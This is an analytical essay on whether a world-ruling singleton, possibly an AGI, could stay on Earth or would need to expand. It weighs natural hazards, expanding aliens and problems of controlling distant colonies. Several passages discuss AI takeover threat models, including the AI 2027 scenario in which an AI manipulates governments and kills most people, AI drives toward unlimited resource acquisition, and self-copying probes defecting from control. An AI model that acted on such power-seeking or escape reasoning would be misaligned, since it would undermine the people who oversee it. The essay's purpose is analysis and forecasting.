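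Off-planet backups could protect against unforeseen disasters. An archive on the Moon, holding copies of the ruling AGI and its records, would not count as expansion if it depended on Earth for repairs, but it would be useful only if enough machinery survived on Earth to read it. A backup that could rebuild an industry alone would give much better protection, but it could also grow into a rival, so the singleton would have to trust it completely. Vaults several kilometers underground would give much of the same protection without that risk, because no impact or eruption in the table would destroy the deep crust everywhere at once.

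### The brightening Sun

The Sun grows about 1 percent brighter every 110 million years. As it does, Earth warms and chemical weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants have too little to live. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate that Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years. In a 2024 model by R. J. Graham, Itay Halevy and Dorian Abbot, land plants survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years if weathering depends only weakly on temperature.

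A singleton could postpone the problem with a sunshade. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed blocking 1.8 percent of sunlight with a cloud of small, thin spacecraft between the Earth and the Sun. They would weigh 20 million tonnes in total and last about 50 years. In a billion years the shade would have to block about 10 percent of sunlight, which would take around 110 million tonnes of spacecraft at the same thickness. Replacing them every 50 years would mean launching 2.2 million tonnes a year, or about 60 launches a day carrying 100 tonnes each. The singleton could do this from Earth, although over such a long time it would surely be tempted to make the shades from asteroids instead.

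Another proposal is to move the Earth. Donald Korycansky, Gregory Laughlin and Fred Adams calculated in 2001 that steering an object about 100 kilometers wide past the Earth about once every 6,000 years could gradually widen the Earth's orbit enough to offset the Sun's brightening. A mistake could cause a collision that would kill nearly everything. Neither scheme requires settlements in space, but a singleton would need to keep either running for hundreds of millions of years without a long interruption.

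In about five billion years, the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core. It will then swell into a giant thousands of times brighter than today, and will probably swallow the Earth about 7.6 billion years from now if nobody has moved it. A singleton that wanted to survive would have to build a self-sustaining home somewhere else before then. So a singleton that never leaves Earth could not last the trillions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider plausible.

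### Aliens that expand

Aliens could end control from one planet much sooner. Hanson and colleagues model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they control, and die out only if another grabby civilization replaces them.

One is a power, *n*, that sets how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time. If evolution must pass through *n* very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life ought to appear in the far future, and humans seem to be surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that finds its sky empty must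 have appeared before they arrived.

The remaining parameters are how often grabby civilizations appear and how fast they spread. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first by treating the present date on Earth as a typical starting date for such a civilization. They infer the speed from the fact that astronomers see no regions under alien control, since slow expansion would leave many huge ones visible in the sky. If the aliens travel at more than about half the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, so few observers ever see them coming.

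With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. This assumes that the descendants are expanding too. If they stayed at home, the aliens would have to come the whole way. The model uses a time scale, *τ*, that compensates for the expansion of the universe and grows as the cube root of the time since the Big Bang. On this scale the meeting falls exactly halfway between our starting date and the aliens' arrival at our home. Converting back to ordinary time, in billions of years since the Big Bang, gives

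*t*(arrival) = 13.8 × [2(*t*(meeting)/13.8)^(1/3) − 1]³.

The table applies this formula to two scenarios for which Hanson and colleagues report meeting times.

| Scenario | 1% chance within | 25% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 6, frontiers meet | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| *n* = 6, aliens reach Earth | 38 million years | 990 million years | 4.7 billion years |
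| *n* = 12, frontiers meet | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |
| *n* = 12, aliens reach Earth | 12 million years | 380 million years | 1.8 billion years |

Staying at home therefore slightly more than doubles the time until contact. Aliens might arrive somewhat earlier than this estimate, because another civilization could arise in the space that humanity's descendants had left empty. When they arrived, a singleton with one planet would face an opponent with many thousands of galaxies. It might survive if they chose to leave it alone, but it could not stop them and so would no longer be a singleton.

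Expansion would not preserve a singleton's supremacy either. Even if it had filled its own part of the universe, it would still meet a power it might be unable to defeat. It would be much better able to bargain or defend itself, which could easily decide whether it survived, but two independent powers would then be within reach of each other.

The forecast depends on the claim that humans are early. But planets around small, dim stars may be uninhabitable, for example because flares strip away their air. If no planet stays habitable for longer than the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years, then with *n* = 6 humans would still be among roughly the first tenth of civilizations to appear, which is only mildly surprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that life could arise in many ways, including on ocean worlds where most of these problems wouldn't matter, though nobody yet knows whether it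 does.

The estimate of *n* is also uncertain. If the hard steps were spread evenly over Earth's habitable period, the habitable time remaining implies about 3.9 of them, while the short time before life appeared implies 12.5. If Graham and his colleagues are right that plants have up to 1.86 billion years left, the first estimate falls to about 2.3. Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may have been no hard steps, and that complex life and intelligence appeared when the environment became suitable.

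*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would see expanding aliens. Machines might spread without capturing the full energy output of stars, so an empty-looking sky would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. This matters less for timing than it may seem, because in the model, halving the speed of expansion also halves the typical distance between civilizations, so they would still meet at the same time.

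How much warning Earth would get depends largely on whether an expanding alien civilization is visible. Suppose a visible one started a billion light-years away and spread at three quarters of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light would reach Earth 333 million years before its ships did. A singleton that began expanding at the same speed when it saw the light would hold everything within 125 million light-years in that direction by the time the two met. A singleton could therefore stay on Earth for now and still have time to react to visible aliens, but it would get no such warning of quiet ones.

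Hanson and colleagues justify the assumption of steady expansion partly by arguing that competition tends to favor species and cultures that spread into new territory, and that distance makes it hard for anyone to stop them all. But a singleton can stop them if it takes control before they leave. If most civilizations come under singletons that prefer to stay at home, grabby civilizations will be rarer than technological ones. The model allows for this, since it needs only a few exceptions, but it can be used to estimate how rare they are only by assuming that humanity might become one of them.

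I would treat the model as a reasonable warning about what could happen over hundreds of millions of years, not as a forecast. Even if all its assumptions are right, the chance of aliens reaching Earth within the next million years is far below 1 percent.

### When a singleton would have to leave

No known natural hazard would require a singleton to expand beyond Earth in the first million years or so. It would need telescopes, interceptors, food stores and well-protected archives, all of which it could build and maintain from the ground. It would be far more likely to lose power through its own mistakes than through an asteroid.

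A singleton could probably keep control from Earth alone for several hundred million years, though with more effort and less certainty than over shorter periods. It would have to cope with lava floods and a gradually warming planet, and it would depend on aliens not arriving early. Between one and two billion years from now, staying would require shading or moving the planet indefinitely. If the grabby aliens model is roughly right, the singleton would by then also have a substantial chance of losing its supremacy to aliens. The swelling Sun sets the final limit a few billion years later.

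## Why a singleton might expand, and what distance does to its control

A singleton that could hold Earth for hundreds of millions of years without leaving might still expand much sooner. It might want the matter and energy of other worlds, or want to keep them from anyone else. It would then have to rule agents it could not reach quickly, and some of them might become independent rivals, which a singleton on one planet does not have.

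### Reasons to want more than one planet

Some expansion would serve only to keep control. A singleton might station self-sufficient machines in the asteroid belt in case anyone evaded its launch inspectors. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" to most of the universe, so that no subgroup could escape to a place without one. The probes might leave the galaxies they reached unchanged. A civilization that could control all its members in some other way would not need the probes for this, though Armstrong and Sandberg think it might still want to reach those galaxies before aliens did.

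A singleton might also expand because more resources would help it achieve its goals. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that this is true of agents with almost any goal. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, so an agent with more of these can usually do better. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to take over other machines, because the extra computing would improve its chess.

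Bostrom developed the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls acquiring resources an instrumental goal, meaning one adopted because it helps achieve another, and he thinks a very wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligent singleton to pursue it without limit. Part of his argument is that the singleton would only have to build and launch one successful self-copying probe, whose descendants would do the rest, so even a small benefit might justify the effort. In one of his examples, a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use the rest of the universe for computers that worked out better ways to run the planet, and for defenses that made it safer. Modest goals don't rule out expansion either. An AI that wanted exactly a million paperclips could keep building instruments to recount them, since it could never be completely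 certain of the total.

An agent that stayed at home would need some reason to do so. It might object to disturbing other worlds, or want to affect the universe as little as possible. It might also be impatient. If it valued each year's results 1 percent less than those of the year before, a result a thousand years away would count for about 1/23,000 as much as the same result today, so it might mine the asteroids but not bother with other stars. Or it might care most about its own supremacy and consider colonies more dangerous than anything they could protect it from. The argument that a singleton would expand because probes take few resources works only if the probes stay obedient, because a disobedient one could eventually take everything the singleton had.

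In a singleton made up of people, the pressure to expand would come from the population. Armstrong and Sandberg write that space enthusiasts, certain religious groups and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe would set off on their own if they could. A dictator could refuse them, but a democratic world government might have to win elections against them.

### Control of Earth before expansion

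*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeover in which expansion into space comes last. In its "race" ending, the leading American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, which both governments believe will enforce a peace treaty. By early 2030, this system's robot industry has filled its special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030, the system kills nearly all people with biological weapons because they are in its way. Its robots then spread through the solar system and by 2035 have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun.

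The scenario is a clear example of a takeover in which space plays no part. The system is effectively a singleton even before it kills anyone. It influences governments and the press so thoroughly that it has little trouble getting permission to build wherever it likes. It then expands into space for resources, not security, since nobody on Earth or elsewhere is left to threaten it. A story can't prove that events would happen in this order, and an AI that found it easier to hide its factories in space than on Earth might expand there before taking over.

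### Why it could wait

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold." A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if and only if a patient system with those capabilities, and with a good understanding of existential risks, could colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe if it faced no intelligent opposition or competition. (Existential risks are dangers that could cause extinction or permanently ruin a civilization's prospects.)

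Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that a wise singleton with only humanity's current technology and intelligence would exceed it. It could put off synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had improved its schools and decision-making and thoroughly reviewed its options. Natural disasters are unlikely to destroy it in the meantime, so it could go slowly and still end up with nearly everything.

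If he is right, an unopposed singleton doesn't need to hurry into space the way a country racing its rivals does. But the threshold applies only to an unopposed singleton, and doesn't show that a singleton could prevent opposition from arising.

A singleton could put off preparing to expand with little loss, because starting to colonize the universe might take surprisingly little effort. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a civilization whose Dyson swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power. It launches probes directly at every galaxy they could reach. Each probe carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI, plus a rocket to slow it on arrival. The launchers stay behind and waste half the energy they use.

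| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan includes spare probes. They send two to each galaxy at the two lower speeds, and 40 at 99 percent of light speed, because hitting even a tiny speck of dust could destroy a probe. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, which they consider a reasonable upper limit, powering the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years with these rockets. They consider the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust the weakest parts of the plan. If there were ten times as many large particles between the galaxies,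 probes would have trouble getting beyond our own small group of galaxies.

Waiting would disadvantage a singleton mainly because the universe is expanding. The expansion carries distant galaxies away ever faster, so some are always passing beyond the reach of probes launched from here. Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a singleton would lose less than one of the table's 4.13 billion galaxies a year. It would lose roughly 0.02 percent of them by waiting a million years, and about 2 percent by waiting 100 million.

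The absolute losses look much worse. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that each century's delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies prevents about 10³⁸ possible human lives. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, thinks about 10⁴⁶ is more likely. But a larger estimate raises both the number of lives lost each century and the number that remain possible, so it doesn't increase the proportion lost by waiting. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

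The low energy needed to launch a probe could also make waiting harder. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, launching one five-kilogram probe would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in four days. A singleton with a Dyson swarm would have many subjects who could supply that much energy, so it could wait safely only as long as it kept them away from the launchers.

### Ruling across a delay

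No order can travel faster than light. The table gives the one-way delay, and the last column shows how long that delay would seem to the mind in Yudkowsky's scenario, which thinks a million times faster than a person.

| From a capital on Earth to | Delay | Delay as a fast mind would experience it |
|---|---|---|
| The other side of Earth | 0.07 seconds | 19 hours |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
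| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 42 years |
| Alpha Centauri | over 4 years | over 4 million years |

A human government could easily rule Mars across a delay of 22 minutes. But if the government were made up of fast minds, its officials on Mars could hold decades of meetings before they heard back from Earth. Even on Earth, messages to its farthest provinces would seem to take about as long as an overnight letter. Travel and construction would speed up much less than thinking, so a rebellion on Mars would still need time to build anything. But the officials there could switch loyalties before anyone on Earth noticed.

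Armstrong and Sandberg would put a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, where it would never be more than about 12 light-minutes from Earth. A singleton could therefore collect up to two billion times the sunlight that Earth receives without ruling anyone farther from Earth than Mars ever gets. It could also send machines to bring material home instead of sending settlers. Either choice would give it much of what it might want from space while keeping everything close enough to police.

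Another star would be much harder to police. The two main stars of Alpha Centauri together shine about twice as brightly as the Sun, so a colony that captured all their light would have twice the power of a singleton that had captured all the Sun's. Suppose the colony rebels as soon as it starts building its swarm. If it works at the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart, it will finish in about 31 years. The news reaches Earth after a little over four years, and the singleton immediately sends a fleet at a tenth of the speed of light. The fleet arrives 48 years after the rebellion, when the colony has twice the singleton's resources. At half the speed of light, it would arrive after 13 years, which might be soon enough.

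In the blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a world government to foresee that interstellar colonies would threaten its control. Its leaders would want either to ban interstellar colonization or to keep the colonies under tight central control, and would also dislike losing status to independent colonies. But distant colonists can't take part in government as equals without dramatically slowing all its decisions. And if one group of descendants breaks away permanently and starts claiming territory, it can undo the government's success in controlling all the others. Hanson thinks such a breakaway becomes more likely as the colonies become more numerous, distant and advanced.

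Hanson would not welcome a ban. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he argues that free expeditions to other stars could restore enough variety to restart the healthy cultural evolution that he fears a world civilization will lose. He admits that the colonists' strange and powerful descendants might soon afterwards compete with Earth for control of the planet. That risk would be a strong reason for the ban if a singleton cared mainly about its own supremacy. As a milder alternative, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggested that humans might want to settle some things for all their descendants before anyone leaves, while everyone still lives on one planet or just above it, because they will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate.

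### The race at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes what would happen if nobody controlled the colonists. "Seeds" land at stars, build up an industry there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. The average number of seeds from one colony that survive the trip is

*G* = *R*/(*CA*),

where *R* is what the colony can spend on seeds by the time it launches them, *C* is the cost of each seed and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive.

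At the very front of the wave, *G* has to be 1. If it were more than 1, some colonists could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, lose more seeds on the way and still grow in number. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until *G* falls to 1. A colony that can produce a million seeds then sends them on trips so fast and dangerous that, on average, 999,999 fail.

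The colonists at the front descend from those who gave up everything else to get there first, because those who stayed to enjoy their star fell behind. This can happen even if the original colonists weren't greedy or reckless. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, since the colonists would use up whatever allowed fast growth and ignore resources that took longer to exploit. A singleton can prevent this kind of selection on one planet, but it would return if the singleton lost control of its colonies.

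Hanson assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, are free to act on them, and have been spreading for many generations. A singleton might be able to prevent all three. Armstrong and Sandberg would avoid the many generations by sending probes straight to distant galaxies. No colony would be more than two steps from home, so its values would have little opportunity to drift. *Space races* draws the same contrast with Hanson's model, but notes that the direct plan isn't designed for speed. Colonizers competing among themselves might therefore adopt a different strategy.

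Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes the alternative. If a strong and stable central government kept all its colonists alike for a million years, and they all wanted to expand slowly, then expansion would be slow. He thinks the crucial period begins when competitive colonization first becomes possible. As long as the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun any colonists who deviate. Once technology stops improving, it loses this advantage, and the colonists farthest ahead can do as they like. (Hanson is modest about the forecast. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.)

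This complicates the advice to wait. A singleton that expanded early could count on being more advanced than its colonies for some time, but its safeguards would be poorly tested. If it waited until its technology was perfect, its safeguards would be as good as possible, but its colonists would leave with weapons equal to its own, so it would depend almost entirely on their loyalty. The pressure to go early may be weak in any case, since in Hanson's 1998 model even colonists determined to win the race would not leave their home system in earnest until growth there had begun to slow.

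### Torres and Ćirković

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks nobody could govern a colonized universe. In a 2018 paper, Torres argued that settlers would diverge into many species with their own bodies, minds, religions and politics. These species would fear one another, as people without a government do in Hobbes's account. Messages and ships would be far too slow for any sovereign to keep the peace across interstellar space. Summarizing the argument in Nautilus, Torres concluded that colonizing space might make humanity's annihilation more likely.

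Ćirković objects that Torres treats all distances alike. He says that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years or decades are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have at least some of the effects Torres describes.

He is right that distance is a matter of degree, and Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries with letters that could take a year or more. But Spain's officials in Manila could not copy themselves or build an industry larger than Spain's in 30 years. A delay matters more when more can change before an answer arrives. Colonists that think and multiply quickly might change far more in a few years than any ancient governor could while waiting for orders.

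Ćirković also doubts that distant colonies would fight, because he expects digital minds to leave behind the aggression that natural selection gave humans. This is the weakest part of his reply. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that an AI that wanted to make spaceships would outcompete one that wanted to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its values. That process is also natural selection, and it would favor whoever expanded most effectively, whether or not they were peaceful.

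His argument about defense is better. Invaders would have to bring everything they needed across light-years, while defenders could draw on a whole planetary system and destroy anything worth stealing. Invaders could also take any of billions of undefended stars instead. Hanson agreed in a 2008 essay that invading even a moderately developed colony would rarely be worthwhile, but allowed that long-distance weapons might be practical. It may therefore be possible to wreck a distant system even if conquering it is nearly impossible. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes, traveling at half the speed of light, has as much energy as 116,000 one-megaton bombs, and a planet can't move out of its path.

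If Ćirković is right that defenders have the advantage, Earth could probably survive its colonies becoming independent, even if war followed. But the same advantage would protect a rebel colony from Earth, so the singleton would lose control of the colony and no longer be a singleton.

His last objection is moral. Minds will diverge on Earth too, so if diversity is dangerous enough to justify banning space colonization, it would also justify repression at home. He finds this conclusion repugnant, and acknowledges in a note that much of the argument could apply to Bostrom's singleton. A singleton could tolerate diversity at home, but a ban on colonization would still deny people the freedom to leave, perhaps forever, which is a serious loss even for people who are otherwise free.

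### Colonizers built to obey

In note 23 of his paper on human evolution, Bostrom asks how a singleton could enforce its laws over cosmic distances for millions of years without breaking up. He answers that this seems to be "at root a technical problem." The singleton could give every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One law might require colonizers to make sure their offspring had the same desire. Another could require stricter checks on copying as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. If the singleton didn't yet know how to do this, it could postpone large-scale colonization until it did.

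This would replace enforcement from a distance with loyalty that travels with the colonists, so signal delays would matter much less. A calculation of this report's own shows how reliable the loyalty would have to be. Suppose that the singleton sends out one colonizer, that the number of copies doubles every generation, and that every living copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting in each generation, independently of the others. After *n* generations, the chance that none has defected is about

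exp[−10⁻⁹ × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2)].

| Generations | Copies | Chance of no defection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 99.8% |
| 25 | 34 million | 94% |
| 28 | 268 million | 58% |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12% |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 0.02% |

If a copy could defect only when it was new, the chance that none had defected after 30 generations would be 34 percent instead of 12, but it would fall just as steeply after that. With odds of one in a billion, defection is very unlikely for many generations, then becomes almost certain within a few more.

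Bostrom's stricter checks could solve this, but they would have to make the risk per copy fall faster than the number of copies grows. If the risk halved each time the number of copies doubled, every generation would have the same tiny chance of a defection, and over enough generations a copy would eventually defect. If the risk fell to a third each time, the total risk over all future generations would stay at about two in a billion. Even halving would require a risk of about one in 10¹⁸ per copy by the thirtieth generation, and engineers would have to know that their checks were that good.

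Copies could not keep doubling forever. Bostrom points out that even if colonists spread in all directions at the speed of light, the rate at which they gained resources would grow only as the square of the time since they left. If the number of new copies per year grew the same way, and only new copies could defect, the risk per copy would have to fall faster than the inverse cube of the time. That is much easier than keeping up with doubling, but the checks would still have to improve for as long as expansion continued, and they might stop improving once technology had reached its limits. The singleton would then have to stop making copies or accept that one would eventually defect.

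Sending probes directly to their destinations, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, would reduce the number of generations but not the number of copies. If one probe reached each of their 4.13 billion galaxies, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting, defectors would control about four galaxies from the start. Each probe would then send copies to the stars of its own galaxy. With 100 billion stars per galaxy, that would make about 4 × 10²⁰ copies in two generations.

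The calculation also assumes that defections are independent, but copies of one mind might not defect independently. If a flaw made them all defect under the same conditions, there might be no defections for a very long time and then billions at once. The singleton could use several designs, as it could with its inspectors on Earth, but it would then have to verify that every design was loyal.

A singleton could tolerate some defections if loyal copies contained them. Suppose, for illustration, that defectors double every year and loyal copies every 1.1 years, because their checks slow them down. A single defector among a billion loyal copies would need about 330 years to match their numbers, which would give them plenty of time to stop it. With only 16 loyal copies nearby, it would need 44 years. In the solar system, a radio call for help would arrive within a few hours. At the frontier,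 the 16 might be alone, and if the nearest reinforcements were 30 light-years away, a call for help and the reply would take at least 60 years.
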